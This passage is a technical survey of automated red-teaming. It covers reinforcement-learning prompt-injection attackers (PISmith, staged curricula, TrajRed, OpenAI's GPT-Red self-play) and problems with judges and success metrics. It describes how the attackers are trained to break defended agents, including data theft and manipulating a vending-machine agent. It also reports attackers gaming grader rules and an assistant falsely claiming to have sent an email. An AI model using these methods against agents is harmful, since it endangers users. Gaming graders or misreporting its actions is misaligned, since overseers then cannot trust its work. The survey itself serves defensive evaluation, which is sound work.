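Researchers call the attacker model a policy and write it $\pi_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. A case $z$ consists of a user's task, the content the agent will read and the attacker's goal. For each case, the policy assigns a probability to every possible injected text $p$. The reward $r(z,p)$ is 1 if the target carries out the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the weights that maximise the average reward,

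$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid z)}\big[r(z,p)\big],$$

which is the attacker's single-attempt ASR on the training cases.

Several recent systems do this with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The attacker writes a group of $K$ texts for the same case, and each text gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

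$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Suppose the attacker tries ten different lines in the calendar entry and one gets the greeting sent. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful line has an advantage of 3 and each failed line has an advantage of −0.33. If all ten lines fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

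This is the sparse-reward problem, and a robust target makes it severe. If each text succeeds with probability $s$, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

For groups of ten, this is 65% when $s$ is 10%, but only 1% when $s$ is 0.1%.

When successes are rare, the attacker also learns to repeat the one wording that happened to work, so its texts become more and more alike and it stops finding new attacks. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this entropy collapse, because entropy measures how varied a policy's outputs are.

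### Rewards for novelty

In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained one version of their question writer by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's classification of the chatbot's reply as the reward. This version drew offensive replies more often than their untrained question writers, but its questions grew repetitive, because rewarding only success doesn't encourage an attacker to find different kinds of failure.

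Two papers from 2024 changed the reward to encourage more varied attacks. Hong and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), also rewarded the attacker for novel test cases, so a successful question of a new kind earns more than a copy of an old one. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, this method covered many more inputs than other automated methods and drew toxic replies from a chatbot that human experts had safeguarded. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI generated a separate reward for each attack goal and also rewarded the attacker for differing from its own earlier attempts.

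*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tests attackers on goals not seen in training. A judge that can adapt to any goal supplies the reward. Training improved the attacker on these goals too, although the attacker started as an ordinary model with safety training. A refusal earns no reward, so such training may also remove refusals like those that spoiled nearly half of Hofer and colleagues' searches with GPT-5-mini.

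### Learning from rare successes

RL-Hammer (Wen et al., 2025) trains a prompt injection attacker with a reward only for success. To make that reward less sparse, it trains against an undefended target and a defended one together, so that some attempts succeed from the start. It did poorly as a baseline in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), where its ASR on a small open model was 16.6%, compared with 21.3% for the best fixed template.

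*Learning to Inject* (2026) uses a reward with three parts: whether the attack succeeded, whether the agent still completed the user's task, and how the attack text compares with the best one so far. The comparison presumably helps distinguish between two texts that both failed. Rewarding completion of the user's task trains the attacker to avoid the kind of disruption that would have exposed many of VeriGrey's attacks. On four commercial models, the method's attacks succeeded more often than templates did, and the agents completed more user tasks. However, the method trains on one combination of user task and attacker's goal at a time, until it succeeds or runs out of queries, so it resembles a search more than a reusable attacker.

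PISmith keeps the plain reward of 1 or 0 and changes how the attacker learns from it. Its first change is a bonus for varied output. The bonus grows as successes become rarer, but it applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because a permanent bonus pushes the attacker towards incoherent text.

The second change gives successes more weight. In the calendar example, the one success and the nine failures balance exactly, since 3 equals nine times 0.33. But a failure shows only that one wording didn't work, while a success shows what does. PISmith therefore multiplies the advantage of a success by

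$$\gamma = 1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

whenever the average reward $\bar r$ is below a threshold $\tau$. With $\gamma_{\max}=5$ and a threshold of 0.2, the multiplier in the example is 3 and the success counts for 9.

Yin, Geng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter open model on 100 question-answering examples. They report that it achieved a higher success rate than any of the seven attacks they compared it with, in tests against eight defences and on 13 benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO made almost no progress against one of these defended models.

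### Harder targets in stages

Reweighting successful attacks can't help if no attack succeeds. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran PISmith against GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026 alongside a more expensive flagship, Sol. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases, attackers trained directly against each model failed in all 5,600 attempts on that model. RL-Hammer had no successes either.

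Their solution is a curriculum, in which the attacker trains against one target after another and keeps its weights between targets. Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and measure its success against the candidates for the next target. They then choose the most robust candidate that the attacker sometimes breaks. The table gives the ASR@10 for several sequences of targets.

| Targets in training | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
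|---|---|---|
| Only the model tested | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Not every easy target prepares an attacker for Luna. An attacker that has mastered GPT-4o-mini still almost never breaks Luna, so it gets almost no reward when the next stage begins. GPT-5-nano may work better because OpenAI trained it more like Luna, though the experiment doesn't test this.

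The attackers trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks. Against Terra, the final attacker succeeded on 58.3% of GitHub cases, 45.0% of daily-life cases and 31.7% of shopping cases. Much of its skill therefore carried over to other domains. It also succeeded on 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna without further training. Against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, its success rate rose from 35.5% to 82.3% after it trained against that model.

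### Credit for partial progress

Another way to handle sparse reward is to give failed attempts partial credit. Zhu and Yang's system, TrajRed, compares the agent's tool calls with a reference path, the sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The score is the fraction of the calls on that path that the agent made in order. If the attacker wants the agent to search the contacts, read an address and email a greeting to it, an agent that stops after reading the address scores 2/3.

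The attacker doesn't learn from this score directly. TrajRed has it write ten versions of an injection template for each case, runs the agent on all of them, and pairs versions whose scores differ by at least 0.1. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better text in each pair. A pair with a larger gap in scores counts for more:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\Delta R\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

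Here, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse texts, $\Delta R$ is the gap, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the untrained attacker, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training lowers this loss by making the better text more probable relative to the worse one.

Zhu and Yang tested five versions on held-out AgentDojo cases, with Qwen3-4B as the target:

| Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
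| Trained to imitate successful texts | 26.7% |
| Untrained | 28.0% |
| Preferences based on success or failure | 37.0% |
| Preferences based on progress, without weights | below 37.0% |
| Preferences based on progress, with weights | 41.8% |

Most of the gain came from learning by comparison. Progress scores helped only with the weights, probably because small differences in progress are mostly noise. The strongest earlier method, AdvAgent, reached 34.9%. These figures are averages over AgentDojo's four domains, and two thirds of TrajRed's lead comes from 16 cases in Slack. Counting every case equally reduces the lead from 7 points to about 4.

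The progress score can also reward behaviour that the attacker didn't cause. In one of Zhu and Yang's examples, the user wants to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages, and the attacker wants every message posted to a website. The attacker's path has six calls, and five of them list and read the channels, which the user's task needs anyway. A fixed template scored 0.833 here without succeeding, and an agent that ignored the injection could have scored the same. TrajRed compares only texts written for the same user task, which should cancel most of this effect in training.

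This experiment doesn't show that TrajRed works when rewards are severely sparse. The untrained attacker already succeeded 28% of the time, and it supplied all the training pairs. If the target never made even the first malicious call, every score would be zero and there would be no pairs. The score also gives no partial credit when the goal needs only one call, such as emailing a greeting to a known address.

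### GPT-Red

OpenAI combined several of these ideas at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's recent production models.

In the usual setting, GPT-Red can rewrite one tool result, such as the description in a calendar entry, or change a few unprivileged files. It can't alter the user's request or the agent's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content, and can query the target model a limited number of times. Sometimes it also receives the target's full run and token probabilities, which a stranger sending a calendar invitation wouldn't have.

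To query the defender, GPT-Red writes a draft to a file and passes it to a tool. The tool inserts the draft in the fixed place, runs the defender, and returns the result with feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the draft or write a program that tests many variants. In one task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues tested the value of sequential queries by having a frozen model, rather than GPT-Red, try to make a GPT-5-series defender break its operator's instructions. With the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it could see its earlier results than when every attempt was independent, and the advantage was clearest with many queries. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 at equal numbers of queries, so training added to the benefit of sequential queries.

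### Seven steps of self-play

In self-play, attacker and defenders train at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

1. Choose an environment, which includes a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in a tool result, and give the attacker a goal.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit a final version. Discard the test runs.
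4. Check that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns zero reward.
5. Insert the attack and resume the defender's run from that point.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the user's task.
7. Update both models.

The fourth step stops GPT-Red from earning rewards for things a real attacker couldn't do, such as changing how a search tool works. Programs and language models make these checks, and may also enforce a length limit or the tool's data format. The attackers still found weaknesses in the grading, often by learning to exploit ambiguous instructions. For example, they asked for a reply in Chinese where the grader's rule against symbols would count the characters as a violation.

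The sixth step gives the defender an incentive to keep completing tasks, since a model that ignored every tool result would resist every injection but be useless as an assistant.

Self-play also creates a curriculum without anyone choosing the sequence of targets. The attacker's success rate rises when it finds a new approach and dips when the defender learns to resist it. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new. (*TriPlay-RL* trains a third model as well, an evaluator that scores both sides.)

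When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, so that no single approach would always work. In one test with nine frozen defenders, the attacker learned to look for each model's own weaknesses, and attacks built for one didn't always work on the other eight.

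### GPT-Red against humans and GPT-5.5

OpenAI's July 2026 blog post *GPT-Red* compares the attacker with people who had taken part in a public injection contest. On an internal copy of the contest's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-5.5, as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it couldn't query the target and much better when it could, though still worse than GPT-Red. The blog post presents the figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper describes the same comparison as average attack success rate, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios and classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

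GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 also attempted ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling a customer's order.

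### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6 and had used earlier versions of the attacker on previous models. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain and the entire agentic coding domain.

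| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, on Sol | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | under 4% |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the contest | 0% |

The rate for imitated reasoning was 94.8% on GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.6 clearly improved against that attack. The fourth row is the best measure of general robustness, because it covers attacks and tasks unlike those in training, and it shows by far the worst result. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that over 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model, compared with fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. The human attacks were fixed texts replayed on a newer model, so the 0% rate is weak evidence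 of how well that model would resist a person who can adapt to it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and didn't refuse legitimate requests more often. But the improvement seems specific to injections. GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol about as resistant to them as GPT-5.5.

### What outsiders can check

All these figures for GPT-Red and for GPT-5.6's resistance to it come from OpenAI. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, because OpenAI has released neither the attacker nor the details of its training. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that malicious users can't access the model's capabilities.

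OpenAI's system card reports that Luna, a GPT-5.6 model, resists 99.9% of known injections through connected services and 89.7% of a stronger set aimed at search and function calls. In independent work by Yin, Jin and colleagues, an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, trained in stages against targets up to Terra, succeeded against Luna in 69.6% of single attempts on AgentDyn. The tasks differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but Luna was clearly vulnerable to a newly trained attacker despite its high score on known attacks.

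OpenAI's results may also look better because GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, though it could query GPT-5.6 during the tests. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained their attacker directly against Luna and Terra, which is a harder test of a defence. They didn't test Sol, whereas OpenAI's results for GPT-Red refer to Sol or simply to GPT-5.6, so the results may also differ because Sol is more robust than the two cheaper models.

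## Deciding whether a generated input succeeded

In OpenAI's self-play, some attackers earned rewards by exploiting the grading rules instead of beating the defender. Other generators can fail in the same way because they rely only on an oracle or a feedback signal to determine success. Software testers have long faced the oracle problem, which is how to tell correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, since decades of progress in generating inputs did little to help testers check the results.

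An oracle, which decides whether an input made the system fail, can be compared with a hypothetical ground truth that is always right. A real oracle can raise a false alarm or miss a failure, and in general it can't avoid both. False alarms inflate the measured attack success rate (ASR), and misses lower it.

### Oracles for parsed targets

The simplest oracle is a crash. A tester can use it without knowing what the program is for, because hardly any program is supposed to crash. But many faults don't cause one. A C program that reads the 501st item of a 100-item array may get whatever is stored there and keep running.

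Memory checkers detect when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes a checker that surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and records which bytes the program may use. The compiler adds a check before each read or write, and the program stops with a report when it touches a forbidden byte. Released memory also stays forbidden for a while.

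AddressSanitizer, a memory-error checker, slowed programs by 73% on average and found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. According to Serebryany and colleagues, it has no false positives. It can still miss bugs, because a read far past the end of one block of memory can skip the forbidden zone beside it and land in another valid block.

Comparing the outputs of two implementations, as compiler testers do with Csmith's programs, can reveal wrong answers that don't involve memory. With three or more implementations, a tester can take a majority vote. Comparison misses any fault that the implementations share.

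SQL injection is harder to detect, because the database works as designed while it runs the attacker's text. Scanners that see only the website often treat a server error as a sign of success, but *Toss a Fault to Your Witcher* (Trickel, Pagani and colleagues, 2023) points out that an unrelated bug can cause the same error. The paper's fuzzer, Witcher, instead detects when the user's text makes a query malformed, which means the text has escaped its field and changed the query's structure. Witcher found 90 vulnerabilities in 18 web applications, 67 of them new.

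A tester can also look for visible evidence that a query ran. If someone enters 1 + 2 as the number of stars and the site returns three-star rooms, some program must have evaluated the text as code. AgentFuzz used the same idea when it inserted a command to print the number 1.

### Oracles for language models

A language model that gives a forbidden answer hasn't crashed or broken any formal rule, so testers need other oracles. Each makes characteristic errors:

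| Oracle | What it can wrongly count as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | Nonsense, or a polite change of subject | An apology followed by a full answer |
| Trained classifier | A harmless reply with alarming vocabulary | Harm in a style absent from its training data |
| Judge | A long reply that sounds compliant but gives nothing | A reply containing text that misleads the judge |
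| Human review | Convincing instructions that wouldn't work | Failures that nobody had time to read |
| Program that inspects the agent's final state | An action that the user's own task required | Harm that the tester didn't specify |

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, report that judges have largely replaced lists of refusal phrases, but that many judges still count any reply without a refusal as a success. They also warn that a defence resembling the judge can get a perfect score by blocking every reply the judge would flag, even though harmful replies that both miss still get through.

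*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that LLM judges can still be manipulated, and that their resistance depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

### LEST

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) measured how often automated verdicts are correct. Their method, LEST, takes safety claims from developers' documentation and looks for prompts that contradict them. They found 56 claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 29 of which could be tested by prompting. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.

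The tests began with 97 seed prompts, all harmful requests from a public collection called SORRY-Bench. Seven mutation operators changed them:

- replacing words with near-synonyms
- inserting an adjective or adverb
- deleting an adjective or adverb
- changing the first person to the third
- changing the third person to the first
- paraphrasing the whole prompt
- swapping one identity term, such as a religion, for another.

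A mutant could go through several operators in turn. Automatic checks removed mutants that were ungrammatical, unnatural, nearly identical to the seed or too far from it in meaning. A final selection left 1,836 mutants. Both models answered each one, giving 3,672 responses, and three automated classifiers voted on whether each response refused or complied. LEST flagged a failure when a model had refused the seed but complied with the mutant, and three researchers reviewed every flagged case.

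The classifiers flagged 312 failures, and the researchers confirmed 19. Per response, the apparent and confirmed failure rates are

$$\frac{312}{3672} \approx 8.5\%, \qquad \frac{19}{3672} \approx 0.52\%.$$

Only 3,417 of the responses could count as failures, because the models had answered some of the seeds. Among these 3,417 responses, the rates are 9.1% and 0.56%.

One source of error was that a mutant may not keep the meaning of its seed. Suppose the seed is, "How can I secretly read my colleague's diary?" One mutation replaces "diary" with "journal", and another deletes "secretly". The result could be an innocent question about a scientific publication, and a model that answers it hasn't failed. Only 88 of the 312 flagged mutants clearly kept the seed's harmful intent. The intent had changed in 159, and the other 65 were unclear or the researchers disagreed about them.

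In a sample of 150 mutants from the whole set, 134 had kept the harmful intent, a much higher share than among the flagged mutants. Flagged mutants had lost it more often because a model is most likely to answer mutants that have become harmless. If the sample is representative, a mutant that had lost its intent was roughly 15 to 20 times as likely to be flagged as one that had kept it. A tester therefore can't confirm that the flagged failures are real by checking a sample of all the inputs.

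The other error was counting responses as compliant when they only looked compliant. A model might reply to the diary question by explaining why people keep diaries and suggesting that the user talk to the colleague. This reply stays on topic and doesn't refuse, but it doesn't help anyone read the diary. Of the 88 mutants that kept their intent, only 19 got a response that the researchers agreed was compliant, so most of the flagged failures would still have been false positives even if every mutant had kept its intent.

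The errors also varied by subject, as the published counts show when added up for the two models:

| Subject | Flagged | Confirmed | Apparent rate | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 209 | 5 | 17.1% | 0.4% |
| Harmful and violent content | 43 | 13 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Mental health and self-harm | 60 | 1 | 6.3% | 0.1% |

Judged by the classifiers, fairness was by far the weakest area, but most of the confirmed failures involved violent or otherwise harmful content. These numbers are too small for a firm ranking, and the order changes again if we count model-seed pairs instead of responses. At least one mutant produced a confirmed failure in 3 of 33 pairs (9%) for fairness, compared with 7 of 110 (6%) for harmful and violent content.

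Rerunning the tests doesn't remove the false alarms. Moshood and colleagues sent each flagged mutant four more times, and the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliant. Since people had rejected most of the original labels, much of this consistency must come from repeated classifier errors.

The confirmed rate is uncertain too. Nobody reviewed the responses that the classifiers hadn't flagged, and if 1% of those were real failures, there would be about 31 more. The reviewers agreed moderately with each other, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

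One case the researchers present as a counterexample is also debatable. The seed was a request for slurs to use against one ethnic group, and the mutant was a question about which slurs would be used against another. Claude Opus 4.8 listed some, framing the list as potentially useful for content moderation. A moderator could plausibly ask the mutant question, so other reviewers might have decided the intent had changed.

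Even so, the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine documented claims that LEST could test by looking for refusals. A model can therefore refuse more than 99% of the mutants and still fail to meet most of the claims tested.

### Why search makes judge error worse

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If a share $s$ of attempts truly succeed, and a judge catches all of these but also flags a share $f$ of the failures, then the share of flagged attempts that are real, called the judge's precision, is

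$$\frac{s}{s+f(1-s)}.$$

With $f = 1\%$, the precision is 92% when one in ten attempts succeeds, 50% when one in a hundred does, and 9% when one in a thousand does. The same judge's positive verdicts are therefore less reliable for more robust targets.

LEST's generator never used the classifiers' verdicts. When a generator does use a judge's score, it favours whatever scores well, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose a fuzzer tests 1,000 versions of the line in the calendar entry, and a judge scores the assistant's final reply from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as success:

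| What the assistant does | Versions | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the greeting | 5 | 8 |
| Claims to have sent it but hasn't | 10 | 9 |
| Ignores the line | 985 | 3 or less |

The judge is right about 990 of the 1,000 versions (99%). But if the fuzzer keeps the ten highest-scoring versions as seeds, it keeps only failures, in which the assistant claimed to have sent an email but didn't. Mutating these seeds will probably produce more false claims without making the assistant more likely to send an email.

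Repeated sampling also collects false alarms, even when the judge doesn't guide the sampling. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers five attacks on four open models. The researchers used one judge to select replies that seemed harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, although its printed percentages are reversed. Four other judges classified a balanced subset and, on average, did little better than chance.

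A second judge adds little when the first has flagged a reply. This doesn't mean that judges are useless on ordinary replies, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. Correcting for the judge's precision especially affected Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards.

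The evidence on optimisation is less clear. One of the attacks used a judge's verdicts to guide its search, and people didn't rate its later outputs as more harmful than its early ones. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so the search may have made little progress.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are real successes. It also recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's errors are independent and its precision is 22%, it takes ten flagged replies to have a 90% chance that at least one is a real success.

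Both remedies have limits. Precision has to be measured on similar attacks and subjects, since in LEST it ranged from about 2% to 30% between subjects. A vote among judges helps little because judges often make the same errors. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time.

A noisy judge can guide a search as long as a stricter check counts the successes. Hofer and colleagues used this approach in their TAP searches. In the calendar example, a program that checks the outbox would count the five real successes and none of the ten false ones.

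However, the stricter check corrects only the count of successes. If the judge's scores steer the search towards false claims, the fuzzer wastes queries on them and the assistant looks safer than it is. A tester can guard against this by running the stricter check on the top candidates in every round and changing the judge if few pass.

### Comparing related inputs

A tester who doesn't know the right response may still know how two responses should be related. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes $e^x$. Since $e^{a}e^{-a}=1$ for any $a$, its answers for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1. Similarly, adding `AND beds = 2` to a hotel search should never increase the number of rooms returned, whatever the database holds.

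LEST is a metamorphic test of refusals. For a request $x$ and a mutation $m$, its relation is

$$\text{refuses}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refuses}(m(x)) \quad \text{if } m(x) \text{ has the same intent as } x.$$

People can prove this condition for WAF-A-MoLE's SQL mutations, but for prompts they have to judge it case by case. The relation also misses failures when a model gets both inputs wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with three of the unmodified seeds and GPT-5.5 with four, so mutants of those seeds could not reveal a failure.

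Some metamorphic relations apply even when two texts differ in meaning. For example, adding a stranger's line to a calendar entry shouldn't change which tools the assistant calls if the line is irrelevant to the user's task. This test could reveal harmful actions that the tester hadn't thought to look for. Agents vary from run to run, though, so the tester has to compare rates. If the assistant searches the contacts in 2 of 50 ordinary runs and in 14 of 50 runs with the line, chance is an unlikely explanation. Barr and colleagues describe statistical versions of metamorphic testing for programs like this.

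According to Moshood and colleagues, a defence called JailGuard makes several mutated copies of an input and treats diverging responses as a sign of attack.

### Harmful content and harmful actions

In earlier research on image classifiers, an attack succeeded if a small change to an image produced the wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the reply is harmful, but Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Leaving the definition to a judge is circular, because "harmful" then means whatever the judge labels harmful. It is also unclear which attacks should count. For example, if an attacker supplies a harmful text and the model repeats it on request, the model has produced harmful content but given the attacker nothing new.

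Human reviewers can't always tell whether an input succeeded, because non-experts often don't know whether dangerous instructions would work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore asked its reviewers to rate whether the model complied, even if its instructions would fail in practice. This is reasonable for testing refusals, but it doesn't measure danger. A study that measures compliance and one that measures danger could correctly reach opposite results for the same reply.

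Rando and colleagues question whether jailbreaks are easier to define than attacks on images, even if a model should never produce certain content in any context. They argue that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless questions, so that no single reply contains the forbidden content. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions. One example is the task in *Claudini*, where a model had to output ten particular tokens. Rando and colleagues still see value in loosely defined demonstrations when the potential harm is clear and immediate.

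Prompt injection often has a clearer goal than a jailbreak, so a program can check directly for success, as in AgentDojo. But the environment is still a simulation, and each new task needs its own tools, data and checks. Rando and colleagues note that many studies avoid this work by using a simpler simulation and relying on a judge.

A program's result also depends on how precisely the tester specified the goal. Kurakin and colleagues' threshold of 0.99 would reject an email that reached the right stranger with a differently worded greeting, while a judge would probably count it as a success. It is therefore useful to run both the program and the judge, and have a person read the cases where they disagree. In the calendar example, they would disagree on the ten versions that made the assistant claim to have sent an email it never sent. These attacks failed, but an operator would still want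 to know that a stranger's text can make the assistant give its user false information.

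## Comparing generators by success, variety and cost

Even with a perfect oracle, the generator with the higher attack success rate (ASR) may not be better. ASR depends on how many attempts each generator gets, what it knows about the scenario, whether it trained beforehand and which target it attacks. ASR also doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the generator found, which matters to a developer who has to fix them.

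### What a success rate depends on

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a published comparison in which varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG succeeded on 31%. The sampling method collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG got only one reply per request. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is stronger.

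The researchers also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that made the output very random, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a new method tested with many tries should have to beat simply repeating the plain request. Some of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't harmful, which probably inflates both figures.

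Judge errors can also distort a comparison between two targets. If a judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, a true success rate of $\alpha$ leads on average to a measured rate of

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks on two models both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. On the first model, it catches 90% of the successes but counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

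Some generators can also choose their own tests. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches an agent for injection weaknesses without a fixed list of goals. In AgentDojo's environments, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the target, 52.4% of its tests succeeded, compared with at most 0.7% for VeriGrey and two other attackers. But ASPIRE chooses the harm, the place to plant the text and the user's request, so it can look for easy combinations, while the other published attackers had to achieve fixed goals during fixed user tasks. Success rates also depend on the target, since VeriGrey had achieved about 71% of its goals on GPT-4.1 (with up to 100 runs per user task).

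### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set is a list of attack texts that testers replay on every model. It takes few resources to run and is repeatable, and a developer can use it to check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. However, it is a poor guide to how a model will do against someone who writes new attacks.

In a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One model trained to resist injections let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive attacks.

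The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and didn't limit how much computation it used. Their success rates therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need or which defence is best. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of scenarios, while the participants in a human contest together succeeded in all of them. An adaptive test that finds no successful attack is thus only weak evidence that a defence works.

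An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a fixed test set allows, so part of its advantage could come from repetition. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separate the two effects. In their benchmark of 21 scenarios, an attacker model has up to 15 rounds and sees all the earlier replies, while the defender starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Counting only the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of the contests, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%. (In their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

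In a rerun of three scenarios, an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts won none of 36 contests, while an attacker with the full history won 13 of 36 within the same limit of 15 attempts. So at least on these scenarios, most of the gain came from learning from earlier attempts rather than from repetition.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the texts from 62 successful contests as a fixed test set. The replays worked 67% of the time on the model the attacker had originally beaten and 12% of the time on the other two. A test set built from one model's failures can therefore make other models look safe. Its results also depend on which model supplied the texts. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

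### The weakest point

A target that resists nine techniques and gives in to the tenth isn't robust, because an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express this with a survival rate $R_c$, the share of scenarios in which the target holds out against the best attacker restricted to techniques of class $c$. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all classes and a tester tries only a subset $S$, then

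$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in \mathcal{C}} R_c.$$

Suppose the calendar assistant withstands false claims of authority in 95% of scenarios, text in other languages in 90%, and fictional framing in 40%. A tester who leaves out fictional framing will report 90% as the assistant's lowest rate, when it is actually 40%.

An adaptive attacker that is free to use any technique can still miss the most effective one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood it in 36%.

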